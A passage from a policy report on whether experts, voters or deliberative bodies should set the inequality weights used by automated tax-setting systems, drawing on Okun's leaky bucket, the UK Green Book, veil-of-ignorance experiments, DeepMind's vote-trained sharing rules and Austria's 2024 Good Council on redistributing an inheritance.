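The question about lost money comes from the American economist Arthur Okun. In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), he imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket, where the leak stands for administrative costs and for the work and saving that taxes discourage. He asked readers how large a leak they would accept. For a transfer from the richest 5 per cent of families to the poorest fifth, he would stop when the leak reached 60 per cent.

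If the rich families had nine times the income of the poor ones, Okun's answer would imply an inequality aversion of about 0.42. At the Treasury's 1.3, he should have accepted a leak of 94 per cent. Okun favoured redistribution, so the Treasury's figure is more egalitarian than it may look to someone reading it in a manual.

Later researchers put the question to other people. Amiel, Creedy and Hurn, in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality* (1999), asked students and got values mostly well below 1. Pirttilä and Uusitalo, in *A 'Leaky Bucket' in the Real World* (2010), asked a representative sample of Finns two kinds of question. The answers about the bucket implied a value below 0.5, but choices between societies with different spreads of income implied a value above 3. In the £1,000 example, a value of 0.5 means that half the money must arrive, while a value of 3 means that less than 2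 per cent is enough.

This is probably partly because the bucket draws attention to a loss. Somebody hands over money and most of it disappears, which feels like waste, whereas a choice between two societies shows nobody losing anything. The cause of the leak may also matter. A respondent might accept a loss that arises because some high earners choose to work less, but reject the same loss to paperwork, and the formula treats both alike. Others may object to taking the money at all. If someone would refuse the transfer even with no leak, the answer reflects their views on property more than on inequality, and converting it into a low *ε* misreads it.

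People's views may also not fit the formula. Someone who wants at least half the money to arrive when one household has four times the other's income should, according to the formula, accept a quarter when the richer household has 16 times as much. If they don't, an interviewer can point out the mismatch and ask which answer they would like to change. They might revise one, or explain why a single exponent doesn't describe what they think. A survey that asks only one question can't reveal such a mismatch.

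This is a fair objection to entering the average survey answer into an optimiser, but a weaker argument for having officials choose instead, because expert estimates also depend on method. Expert estimates fall in a narrower range, partly because most of them try to measure the same thing, the value of money to people at different incomes, and leave out other reasons a person might have for caring about inequality.

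### Why an estimate of welfare is still a moral choice

Governments can agree on the evidence and still choose different weights. Suppose researchers proved that an extra pound does 2.46 times as much good for a person with half the median income as for a person at the median. A government that wanted the largest total of well-being would use an exponent of 1.3. One that agreed with Parfit's priority view, that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, would choose a higher exponent. One that thought people were largely entitled to what they earn would choose a lower exponent or refuse to use weights.

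The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends weights by arguing that a weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare whoever receives it, so everyone's welfare counts equally. This is a good argument against counting unweighted dollars and calling the total "welfare", but it doesn't establish that the state should maximise total welfare. The Economic Policy Institute's "empirical flaw" argument has the same limit.

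The Treasury calls its 1.3 an elasticity, as if it were purely a fact about how people experience money, while the two reviewers call it inequality aversion. A submission from the research centre CETEx, *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026), lists levels of inequality aversion among the ethical considerations a government can take into account. The reviewers' and CETEx's description seems more accurate to me.

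In the invented example at the start of the report, policy B scores higher than policy C only if the exponent is above about 2.2. An optimiser would therefore choose C at 1.3 and at every other value in the experts' plausible range of 1 to 1.5. That range excludes the view of citizens who prefer B for the sake of the poorest third, even though they could hold it without being mistaken about how much money benefits people.

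### One number for the whole government

The best practical argument for expert specification is consistency. Suppose one ministry uses an exponent of 1.3 and another uses 0.5. The first approves a scheme that takes £1,000 from a household at twice the median and delivers £200 to one at half the median. The second rejects a scheme that takes the same amount and delivers £400. If the government swapped the two decisions, the poorer household would get twice as much and the richer one would pay no more. Nobody can defend the original pair of decisions on any view about equality. If a separate public meeting set each programme's weights, such pairs would be common.

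This shows that a government needs one number, or at least a good reason for each exception, but it doesn't show who should pick the number. Parliament could vote on an exponent once, and the Treasury could then apply it everywhere. The Treasury's specialists also used 1.0 and 1.3 side by side for similar ideas, so expertise did not guarantee consistency.

Applying one number everywhere can also have strange results. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* discusses rules that save lives. Richer people will pay more to reduce a small risk of death, but American agencies normally count every life equally. This amounts to assuming that the welfare weights would exactly cancel the difference in what people will pay, which they might not. If what people would pay rose in proportion to their income, an exponent of 1.4 would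 make saving a person on half the median income count 32 per cent more than saving a person on the median. Few people who favour higher weights for poorer households have this in mind. Specialists are good at finding such problems, which is a reason to have them check any number the public chooses.

The Green Book also uses its number differently from how an optimiser would. HM Treasury requires analysts to show the weighted and unweighted results together. It warns that no single measure is enough to judge value for money, and leaves decision-makers to balance the considerations in each case. A minister can look at both results and overrule the weights. Freeman and Groom want less latitude on the discount rate. They favour one figure for any given risk and time span, with no alternative rates, so that the result reflects "HM Treasury's single best view of what constitutes social welfare".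 An optimiser would need that kind of single view for everything. If a government copied 1.3 from the manual into a tax planner, ministers would no longer decide how much notice to take of the experts' number.

### Lobbyists, elections and minorities

Defenders of expert specification can also point to how politicians set taxes. A party may favour a region whose votes it needs shortly before an election, and an industry with good lobbyists can win an exemption that nobody would propose as a general rule. A fixed formula makes such favours harder to grant, because officials choose the exponent before they know which projects it will favour, and a lobbyist can't easily argue that one company's shareholders deserve a weight of 2. For similar reasons, many countries don't let elected politicians set interest rates.

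The recent history of both formulas gives this argument only modest support, because politics affected them even though experts had written them. The American weights had applied to all new rules for 30 days when a new president ordered their removal. Officials had adopted them through guidance, so a president could cancel them the same way, without a vote in Congress. In Britain, the 2025 review began because regional leaders had complained for years that the Green Book held back investment outside London and the south-east. Corry (2026), in *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, welcomes the revised manual but thinks political will in Westminster and Whitehall is the key to more productive investment across the country. A number that a legislature had debated and passed might last longer, since a later government would have to argue against it in public. Interest rates are also a poor comparison,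 because central banks usually pursue a target that the law or a minister has given them.

The argument that official weights protect minorities is harder to answer. A middle-income majority could vote for weights that benefit itself and leave little for the poorest tenth. It could also give less weight to immigrants or single parents. The official formula uses only income and household composition, so an unpopular group with low incomes gets the same high weight as a popular one.

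But a formula can also overlook a minority. A disabled man with a median income has a weight of 1, even if he spends a third of his income on equipment and care, because the formula adjusts for the number of adults and children in a household but not for the cost of a disability. In Britain, the main protection for groups like his in this kind of decision is the duty of public bodies to consider equality for the groups that the Equality Act 2010 protects. The Green Book reminds officials of this duty. Parliament passed the act, and people can ask a court to enforce it. In an automated system, the equivalent would be a constraint. Such constraints protect minorities better than an exponent does, whoever chooses it, and leave the majority free to decide the rest.

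### Mill on competence about aims

Most modern defenders of expertise accept the division between ends and means and claim authority only over means. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) went further and wanted every adult to have a vote but educated people to have several. Cerovac (2016), in *Plural Voting and J. S. Mill's Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that Mill rejected an equal say over society's aims as well as its methods, though he had different standards for recognising competence in each.

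Mill feared that equal votes would let manual labourers, then the great majority, pass laws in the interest of their own class. He also feared that political judgment would be too poor. Some scholars treat his proposal as a temporary remedy for such class-based laws. Cerovac disagrees, and quotes Mill calling equal voting wrong in principle because it declares ignorance to be entitled to as much power as knowledge.

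Mill also answered those who say that everyone has an equal claim to control their own government. He pointed out that a vote gives a person power over others as well. This is true of a vote on welfare weights, and nobody has a right to set other people's taxes carelessly. Someone who votes for an exponent of 0 because they misread the question may cost a poor family thousands of pounds, and the family can reasonably ask why that person had a say.

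But this argument applies to experts too. An economist who picks 1.3 also exercises power over that family, so we need to know what makes economists competent to do it. Their training shows that they can estimate how fast the value of money falls as income rises, but not that they are right to give the worse off no further priority. Most of them also have incomes well above the median, so they would be choosing how little weight their own money gets. Mill's fear of class legislation is at least as relevant to a small panel like this as to a large electorate.

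Mill's proposal doesn't support a closed panel. Cerovac explains that Mill wanted everyone to take part, partly because people with different lives notice different things and partly because participation improves them. A careless answer to the leaky-bucket question is a reason to give people the table of weights, an hour of discussion and a chance to change their minds. That would deal with much of the incompetence Mill worried about without ranking citizens by education.

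### Whether a vote can settle what is just

The most philosophical argument for experts starts with the claim that justice doesn't depend on votes. If a majority chose an exponent of 0, hunger would still be worse than having a smaller yacht. Under what Cerovac calls instrumentalism, a political decision is good or bad regardless of the procedure that produced it, and the best procedure is the one most likely to produce good decisions. So if a panel of experts would get closer to the just exponent than the public would, the panel should choose it.

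I think the first part of this is right. Voting for a distribution doesn't make it just, and people who lose a vote needn't conclude that they were mistaken. But the same is true of a panel's decision, so the argument depends on whether the panel is more likely to be right. Experts lack the evidence here that supports their authority elsewhere. A forecast of tax revenue can turn out wrong within a year, but no later event could show that 1.3 was correct and 2 was a mistake, so nobody can build up a record of choosing exponents well. Moral philosophers have thought about the question longer than most people, but they disagree about it as much as citizens do.

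When a disagreement like this persists, the government still needs a number, and a vote can supply one without requiring anyone to agree that it is just. The losing side had the same say as the winners and can reopen the matter at the next election. Experts could still rule out some numbers. A negative exponent, for example, would count a pound as worth more to a rich household than to a poor one, and it is hard to think of a theory of justice that would support that. But reasonable people hold views along most of the range from 0, which counts every pound equally, to very high exponents, which bring the formula close to Rawls's strict priority for the worst off.

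## Experiments in which ordinary people choose the rule of distribution

A government that wanted the public to choose its objective function would have to decide how to ask, because different methods produce fairly clear but different answers. Researchers have had small groups agree on a principle of justice before anyone knew their own pay, shown people tax policies in a survey, and let players vote on a sharing rule after earning money under it.

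### Groups that choose before they know their own income

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, a condition Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximise the group's total well-being, while Rawls thought they would give strict priority to the worst off. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer doubted that one person could work out what a varied group would agree on after arguing about it, so they ran experiments. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) reports on 98 sessions with students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The project's first results appeared in 1987.

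In the basic version, five students read about four principles:

- the highest possible income for the poorest, which is Rawls's rule
- the highest average income
- the highest average income, provided nobody falls below a floor that the group sets
- the highest average income, provided the gap between richest and poorest stays within a limit that the group sets

After a comprehension test, each student practised by choosing a principle and drawing a slip that assigned them to one of five income classes. The chances of drawing each class were 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 per cent, according to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which repeats the experiment with AI agents. Students earned a dollar for every $10,000 of imaginary income. One slip for the lowest class paid $1.30 if the student had chosen Rawls's rule and 60 cents if they had chosen the highest average.

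The group then talked for about 25 minutes on average and tried to agree on one principle by secret ballot. Members could propose principles of their own. If they all agreed, the researchers picked an income distribution that fitted the principle and assigned the students to classes at random. If they didn't, the researchers picked a distribution at random, so the only reward for agreeing was a distribution that everyone had accepted as fair.

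Groups made a choice in 81 of the sessions. About three in four chose the highest average with a floor, ten chose the highest average with no floor, and one chose Rawls's rule. Seven of the 83 groups that needed unanimity failed to reach it. All seven were in Warsaw, where the organisers had mistakenly told students to stop talking and vote after five minutes.

The transcripts help to explain the result. One student said "I don't want to see people starve to death" but objected to any limit on their own income. Another at first liked the idea of raising the lowest income as far as possible, but then wondered why anyone would work hard under that rule. A guaranteed minimum income with no upper limit on income met both concerns.

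Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the design to test whether it was producing the result. In one version, students started with a $40 credit and chose how to distribute losses from it, which should have made them worry more about the worst outcome. In another, the researchers removed every mention of justice, in case students were trying to please them. Only one group overall chose Rawls's rule, so none of the changes can have made groups much more likely to choose it.

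### An agreed principle with an open number

The floor principle had an advantage over the others because it is flexible. With a floor of zero, it is the same as maximizing the average, and with the highest floor the economy can support, it is close to Rawls's rule. Students who disagreed could compromise by moving the floor, so the level they chose may reflect much of their moral disagreement.

The average floor was $11,272 in Florida, $10,269 in Manitoba, $10,983 in Maryland and $19,733 in Warsaw, though only nine Polish groups set one. A sample slip in the practice round's instructions showed floors of $10,000 and $12,000, and all three North American averages fall between them. The students may have relied on these examples to choose a reasonable number.

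A tax optimiser's choice of policy would depend on that number. In the invented example at the start of the report, policy B leaves the poorest third of households with 18,000 a year and gives an average income of 32,000, while policy C leaves them with 15,000 and gives an average of 40,000. With a floor of 15,000 the system chooses C, and with a floor of 16,000 it chooses B. No policy in the table meets a floor above 18,000, so the system would need another instruction.

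It is also unclear how much of the students' choice was about fairness. *Biases in choices about fairness* points out that choosing a distribution behind the veil is equivalent to choosing a gamble, since a society where a tenth of people are poor offers a one-in-ten chance of being poor. Rawls thought people should be very cautious because the stakes were high. Students playing for a few dollars had much less reason for caution, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that they could not put anyone's lifetime income at risk. Atkinson and colleagues' survey found only weak correlations between attitudes to risk and to inequality, which is another reason not to infer one from the other. Still, the students talked about hunger, crime and schooling, which a person thinking only about the gamble would not need to mention.

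The veil of ignorance has uncertain effects. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) reviews experiments that compare people's decisions before and after they learn their roles. Several found that people were more considerate of others before they knew their roles, but other studies found mixed effects or none. Citizens who discuss a real tax system know roughly what they earn, so a government could only ask them to set that knowledge aside.

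### Equal sacrifice in a survey of tax policies

Most economists who calculate ideal taxes assume the utilitarian aim of maximizing total well-being. *The Promise of Positive Optimal Taxation* (Weinzierl, 2012) surveyed Americans to test whether they shared this aim. The survey explained before-tax income, after-tax income and average tax rates, checked that respondents understood them, and then asked them to choose between policies for a society with the US income distribution. Every policy had to pay for the government's spending and allow for people's reactions to taxes. Most earlier surveys had not imposed both conditions, so their respondents could ask for combinations that no government could deliver.

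One policy followed the utilitarian aim. Another followed the principle of equal sacrifice, under which paying tax should reduce everyone's well-being by the same amount. If *U* is well-being, *y* is income and *T* is tax, then

*U*(*y*) − *U*(*y* − *T*)

must be the same for every taxpayer. Suppose extra money loses value at the rate the British Treasury assumes, with an inequality aversion of 1.3. If a person with an income of 20,000 pays 2,000, a person with 80,000 makes the same sacrifice by paying about 11,700. The richer person pays 15 per cent of their income and the poorer one 10 per cent, so the tax is mildly progressive.

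Together they pay about 13,700. If the aim were the smallest total sacrifice, and taxes didn't discourage work, the richer person should pay all of it, because each pound matters less to them and they would still have about 66,300 left. Weinzierl (2012), in *Why do we Redistribute so Much but Tag so Little?*, notes that Mill, the best-known defender of equal sacrifice, was wrong to think that equal sacrifice also produces the smallest total sacrifice.

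Nearly 60 per cent of respondents preferred the equal-sacrifice policy to the utilitarian one. When Weinzierl offered a wider range, 81 per cent chose something other than a purely utilitarian or purely Rawlsian policy, and nearly half of all respondents liked a mixture of utilitarianism and equal sacrifice best. The groups in the earlier experiments had also settled on a compromise, but theirs included a floor that guaranteed a minimum income. Equal sacrifice by itself shares out the cost of government and gives no reason to pay benefits to anyone.

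Some respondents may have chosen the equal-sacrifice policy only because it redistributed less. Weinzierl therefore asked directly how the sacrifice from taxes should be shared, and respondents again preferred a pattern between the two principles. He also asked about tagging, or taxing people according to personal characteristics that predict their earning power. Taller people earn more on average, so a utilitarian planner would tax height. This is inconsistent with equal sacrifice, because two people with the same earning power would give up different amounts if one was taller. Respondents who opposed tags were more likely to prefer policies based partly on equal sacrifice.

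An automated state with a utilitarian objective and access to personal records would search for such tags. Weinzierl calculated the best policy under the mixture his respondents liked most. It did not use height, gender or race, but it kept a benefit for blind people and a progressive income tax. In his earlier paper, giving weight to equal sacrifice also reduced the best top tax rate by seven percentage points. Ministers could instead ban certain tags through constraints, but they would have to think of each one in advance.

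The respondents to Weinzierl's survey were not a representative sample, and he warns that different wording could change the results a great deal. He presents his model as a description of what people seem to want, which a government might reject if it thought the public was biased or misinformed. His respondents chose after reading a short explanation, without discussing the question with anyone. In Stantcheva's experiment, a short video on redistribution changed people's views on tax, which gives some reason to think that discussion could have changed the answers of Weinzierl's respondents too.

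### Weights that depend on more than income

Collecting welfare weights directly would avoid having to name a principle. Weinzierl describes one such approach, by Saez and Stantcheva. Unlike the Treasury's weights, which follow from income, theirs can take any non-negative value, so they can reflect ideas of fairness that a utilitarian formula leaves out.

In an invented example, people give a weight of 0.3 to an heir with an income of 80,000 and 0.6 to a surgeon with the same income. A tax takes 1,000 from one of them and delivers 500 to a poorer person with a weight of 1, a weighted gain of 500. The system approves the tax on the heir, where the weighted loss is 300, but rejects it on the surgeon, where the loss is 600. The Treasury's formula would have to treat the two alike.

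A drawback of flexible weights is that an odd enough set can justify almost any efficient tax code. Weinzierl worries that fully flexible weights would explain nothing, and prefers to state each principle so that others can reject an incoherent one. I think stating principles also has a democratic advantage. If survey respondents gave immigrants a low weight, the number might go into the software without anyone having to defend it, whereas people would immediately oppose a stated principle that immigrants matter less.

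### A sharing rule trained to win votes

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a principle themselves, unlike the AI Economist's designers, who had written its score. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system to find whatever sharing rule players would vote for.

Four people play the investment game online for ten rounds. In every round one player receives 10 coins, and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the version. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and then a rule divides it among the players.

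The trained system was compared with three main alternatives. The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone the same. The libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution plus 60 per cent. The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 2 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10.

Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and the other three each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

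| Rule | Payment to the richer player | Payment to each other player | Richer player's total, with 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player ends the round with fewer than the 10 coins they started with. In the experiment, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others had less, which left a smaller fund to share. Under equal payment, contributions fell from round to round because each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player.

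Training a system on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers built simulated ones. They used records from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks that predicted how much a person would contribute next. They also found that people's votes depended most on their payments relative to the coins they had started with. A simulated player therefore voted for rule A over rule B with probability

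*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.4 × (*r*A − *r*B))),

where *r* is the player's payment divided by their starting coins, added up over ten rounds. The system divided the fund in thousands of simulated games and adjusted its rule to win more votes. Its opponent in training was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among the simulated players.

The researchers then tested the trained rule on 2,508 new people, who played under it and one rival before voting on which to play again for more money. The trained rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 62.4 per cent of votes against human referees, although the referees had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

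The winning rule mostly followed the liberal egalitarian idea, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It was less successful where inequality was greatest. When the poorer players had 2 coins each, it won only 43.5 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, according to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022).

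Koster and colleagues say that their method relieves AI researchers of the burden of choosing an objective. The researchers did not have to choose a theory of justice, but they still decided who could vote, that all votes counted equally, and which rule the system had to beat in training. A different rule to beat might have led to a different winner.

### Majorities and the people they can ignore

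Koster and colleagues warn that a system trained on votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, a danger known as the tyranny of the majority. Under the voting formula, if a new rule raises *r* by 1 for three of the players, each becomes 80 per cent likely to vote for it instead of 50 per cent. If it lowers *r* by 1 for the fourth player, that player's probability falls to 20 per cent. Lowering *r* by 5 instead brings the probability close to zero, but the rule loses only about another fifth of a vote on average. Once somebody is almost sure to vote against a rule, the system can take much more from them with hardly any effect on its score.

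The researchers consider the problem less acute in their game, where the outvoted player is the rich one, as in most real income distributions. The rich player could also respond by withholding contributions. In another test, the team trained a system with simulated players who learned only to maximise their own earnings. When starting coins were unequal, this system paid mainly the three poorer players. Real rich players soon stopped contributing and the fund shrank, leaving everyone worse off, including the poorer players. Overall, 57.2 per cent of voters preferred the original trained rule.

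So the majority had a selfish reason to treat the rich player decently, but a poor minority would have nothing to withhold. If a player had to keep most of their coins to pay for medicine, the winning rule would treat them as a free rider and pay them almost nothing, and the other three players could outvote them.

Koster and colleagues suggest changing the system's score to protect minorities, much as laws do. In the preprint, they mention constraints as one way to do this, without recommending them. A guaranteed floor like the one most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose would be an obvious candidate. But something other than the vote-maximising score would have to determine the level of the floor and whom it covers, or the majority could set it at zero.

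The researchers also reject the idea of "AI government" and want elected people to decide whether to adopt any rule the system finds.

### Vote-trained rules after 2022

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same team, describes a method in which researchers no longer choose the opponent. People play two games under a random rule and vote for the one they prefer. A system learns from those votes and produces a new rule, other people vote on two games under that rule, and the cycle repeats. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know a system will learn from their behaviour may act strategically to influence it. They also call training on votes a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and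 representative leadership.

The rule people prefer can also differ from the one that earns them the most. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a system to maximise the total that four players took home, regardless of whether they liked the rule. The players shared a pool of up to 200 units, which could run out but grew when they paid money back. Players took home about 150 per cent more under the system than under a rule that paid them in proportion to what they had last returned. The system also reduced the Gini coefficient from nearly 0.4 to a little over 0.2.

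The researchers then wrote a simpler rule based on what the system had learned. It mixed equal shares with shares in proportion to what each player had returned, and gave the equal part a weight of (pool size / 200)^22. That weight is 0.2 per cent with 150 units in the pool, about a third with 190, and 100 per cent with a full pool of 200. The players could understand without the formula that the manager, as the game called the rule, was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full.

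Players later earned more under a retrained version of the system than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. They rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI system, because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players only what the AI system was meant to achieve. Even so, if a government used total income as a stand-in for what people want, it could choose a rule they liked less.

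Votes also give no information about people who don't vote. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026), 76 groups of five played a similar game for 25 rounds. In three of the four conditions, players voted each round on whether to reward high contributors, reward low contributors or share equally. Voting cost nothing, 1 unit or 3 units, depending on the condition, and each player received 10 units a round.

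| Condition | Average contribution | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no vote | 3.88 | – |
| Free vote | 6.99 | 2.4% |
| Vote costs 1 | 6.44 | 26.7% |
| Vote costs 3 | 5.12 | 40.0% |

Voting groups contributed more, but the experiment doesn't show that voting itself was the cause. Most active voters chose to reward high contributors, and that rule might have raised contributions even if the researchers had imposed it. The effect of charging people to vote is clearer. When voting cost 3 units, abstainers received 1.84 units more per round from the fund than voters in the same group, after subtracting the cost of voting. They left others to pay for keeping a good rule in place. A system trained on these votes would learn only from the people who were still willing to pay. In a real consultation, people would have to give up an evening or a day's wages, which poorer people may find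 harder to spare.

### How the same people can give three answers

These methods can produce different results even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the citizens of the country with policies B and C meet behind a veil of ignorance and agree on a floor of 16,000. They therefore choose B, because C leaves the poorest third with 15,000. The next day they learn which third they are in and vote. The middle third would have 28,000 under B and 35,000 under C, and the richest third would have 50,000 under B and 70,000 under C. If everyone votes for the policy that gives them the higher income, C wins by two to one.

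A survey might then find that most of the citizens want taxes to demand an equal sacrifice from everyone. Whether B or C does this better depends on each household's pre-tax income, which neither the floor nor the vote reflected. The citizens thought about what a decent society guarantees when they set the floor, their own finances when they voted, and how to share the tax bill fairly when they answered the survey.

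Evidence suggests that real votes lean towards self-interest. After voting, players in the 2022 experiment answered seven questions about the two rules, including which was fairer and which would make them better off. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues report that the answer about personal gain was by far the best predictor of the vote. Their answer about fairness also predicted it, so the players weren't purely selfish, but a system trained on such votes learns mostly what people want for themselves.

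Each answer would also give the software a different kind of instruction. Under the agreement on a floor, it would guarantee the floor and then maximise average income. The survey answer would give it two principles, which somebody must weigh against each other. The votes would give it a prediction of who will prefer which rule, and that prediction would change with the electorate and the competing rule.

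Misinterpreting the citizens' choice can change which policy is selected. If an economist assumed that they chose B over C using the Treasury's type of formula, their choice would imply an inequality aversion above about 2.2. Suppose a new policy would leave the three groups with 16,000, 29,000 and 60,000. The citizens' own principle would select it, because it meets the floor and has a higher average than B. The economist's formula would still select B, because it gives priority to the poorest group even once their income exceeds 16,000, which the citizens never asked for. Officials would need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices to notice the difference.

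I would trust the discussion most for setting a goal, because it is the only one of these methods in which people have to give reasons that others can accept. Votes by people who have lived under a rule are better for testing it. They can show that the rule is unbearable for some people or that nobody understands it, provided officials look at who voted against it and why, and don't simply train the software to win more votes.

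## Two citizens' bodies on wealth and tax: Austria 2024 and Germany 2025

Most people in the experiments above chose between invented incomes or divided a few coins. In Austria in 2024 and in Germany in 2025, citizens drawn by lot spent several weekends discussing the real wealth and taxes of their own country. Neither group dealt with software, but a government that wanted a mini-public to set the goal of a tax system would also have to recruit members, inform them and interpret their conclusions.

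Marlene Engelhorn, who inherited tens of millions of euros from her grandmother and campaigns for wealth taxes, started Austria's Guter Rat für Rückverteilung, or Good Council for Redistribution. In January 2024 she announced that 50 residents would give away 25 million euros of her inheritance and discuss how wealth should be distributed. Austria has had no inheritance tax since 2008, and its taxes on wealth bring in 0.6 per cent of national income, about a third of the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

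### Who volunteered in Austria

The organisers wrote to 10,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over. According to The Nation (2024), the letter presented the project as an heiress's response to a government that would not tax her fortune. A short survey came with the letter and included a question on whether wealth in Austria was fairly distributed.

Haselmayer (2025) reports in *Participation in the Good Council* that 1,424 people registered, or 14.2 per cent of those invited, when about 5 per cent is normal. Members received 1,200 euros per weekend, while the Austrian government's citizens' assembly on climate had paid 100. The organisers also provided interpreters and childcare. The pay probably helped, but the news coverage and the prospect of giving away a fortune may have helped too, and nobody can separate these effects. Haselmayer did find that money mattered most to unemployed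 people and to those with little interest in politics, two groups that such bodies usually struggle to attract.

The volunteers still differed from the population. The share of university graduates was 2.3 times as high among volunteers as in the population, while the share of people with only compulsory schooling was about two-fifths as high. Thirteen per cent of volunteers thought wealth was fairly distributed, compared with about 24 per cent of Austrians.

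The organisers corrected for this with an algorithm that fills quotas while keeping each volunteer's chance of selection as equal as the quotas allow. The quotas covered eight personal characteristics, such as age, income and education, as well as the answer to the fairness question. The council therefore started with 38 members who had called the distribution unfair and 12 who had called it fair. A simple draw from the volunteers would have produced about seven who had called it fair.

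Quotas can only correct for what the organisers measure. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, studied recruitment for another Austrian citizens' assembly and found that participants recruited with the standard invitation differed from other people in how much control they believed they had over their own lives. That belief could easily affect views on whether the poor deserve help, and no population register records it.

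### Six weekends and 25 million euros

The members met in Salzburg between March and June 2024. They spent most of the first two weekends listening to experts on inequality, inheritance, taxation and the philosophy of distributive justice. In one demonstration, they stood in groups that represented parts of the population and received toilet paper in proportion to each group's wealth. The poorest group got a centimetre, and the billionaires got several travel bags full of rolls. One member later told interviewers that she had seen the figures but had not grasped the scale until then.

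The council then divided into groups on economic policy, education and media, health and social policy, housing, the environment, and civic participation. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it made decisions. A member could agree to a proposal, record a concern, or raise a serious objection, which stopped the process until the group had dealt with it. Members could also have a serious objection recorded without blocking progress. This gave a minority more protection than a majority vote would have, though this protection depended on people having the energy to object.

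One member told interviewers that a dominant man in her group proposed organisations that suited him and that the others, who were tired, approved them without discussion. Another member of the same group called it harmonious and well researched. A third member noticed people offering to support one another's projects once the discussion turned to specific sums. In another group, two members pushed for a project that most of the others doubted, and the group eventually agreed to give it much less money.

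Most of the 25 million euros went to existing civil society projects. The rules excluded profit-making organisations, political parties, anything unconstitutional or inhumane, and payments to members or people close to them. Longreads' *How to Give Away a Fortune* (2024) adds that private individuals could not receive money, which would have excluded direct payments to poor households. The total was less than three euros per Austrian resident, so no way of sharing it out could have changed the national distribution of wealth much.

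In June the council presented its grants, with messages to politicians and the public about the distribution of wealth. *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer 2024) reports a survey of 1,002 Austrians conducted shortly afterwards, in which about half had heard of the council. Of these, 49 per cent approved of its choice of projects, 43 per cent of its messages and 41 per cent of how it had divided the money. Fewer than a fifth disapproved of each, and the rest were undecided or gave no opinion.

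### What changed among the members

The organisers commissioned FORESIGHT, a research institute in Vienna, to survey the members just before the first weekend and just after the last. In *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung*, Haselmayer and Schindler (2024) compared the answers of members who answered the same question both times.

| Answer | Before | After | Members compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richest 1% own 40–49% of wealth | 26% | 47% | 34 |
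| The richest 1% should own much less | 68% | 90% | 31 |
| Prefers a wealth tax that starts at €1 million | 51% | 86% | 35 |
| Favours decisions by expert commissions | 66% | 86% | 35 |
| Favours decisions by citizens' councils | 80% | 91% | 35 |
| Favours decisions by votes in parliament | 38% | 47% | 34 |

The percentages make the changes look more precise than they are. The rise from 26 to 47 per cent means that 16 people chose the right bracket instead of nine. More than half still chose the wrong one after six weekends on the subject. The right bracket is also disputable. Haselmayer and Schindler rely on estimates that correct for the very rich people surveys miss. Disslbacher and colleagues also show an international series that puts the share at about 30 per cent, although they think the higher estimates are more likely to be correct.

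Support for expert commissions rose by seven people after members had studied the subject, but this is weak evidence that they wanted experts to set the state's goals. The question didn't say what the commissions would decide or who would appoint them. Members could approve of several methods at once, and even more of them approved of citizens' councils. They may also have been thinking of the experts they had just met, who answered their questions patiently, rather than an economist who chooses a welfare weight without consulting anyone.

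Only 39 of the 50 members answered the second survey. Nine people who had answered the first one dropped out. Seven of them were men, and the nine as a group were more interested in politics than those who stayed. If some of them left because they disliked the results, the figures would exaggerate how satisfied and united the council was.

The evaluation also had no control group, so it could not separate the council's effect from that of anything else that happened that spring. When they registered in January, about three-quarters of the members whose answers were compared thought wealth was unfairly distributed. By March, before the first lecture, more than 90 per cent did, and by June 97 per cent. Much of the balance that the quota had created was therefore gone before the discussion began. Media coverage may have changed some minds, or people may have given the answer they thought the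 council expected.

### A comparison with volunteers who were not chosen

Haselmayer and Schindler mentioned that a study with a control group was in preparation, and it came out as a working paper in October 2025. In it, Disslbacher and colleagues compared members with volunteers whom the algorithm had not selected, to estimate how taking part affected people. They also compared those volunteers with a sample of the general population, to show how volunteers differed from it.

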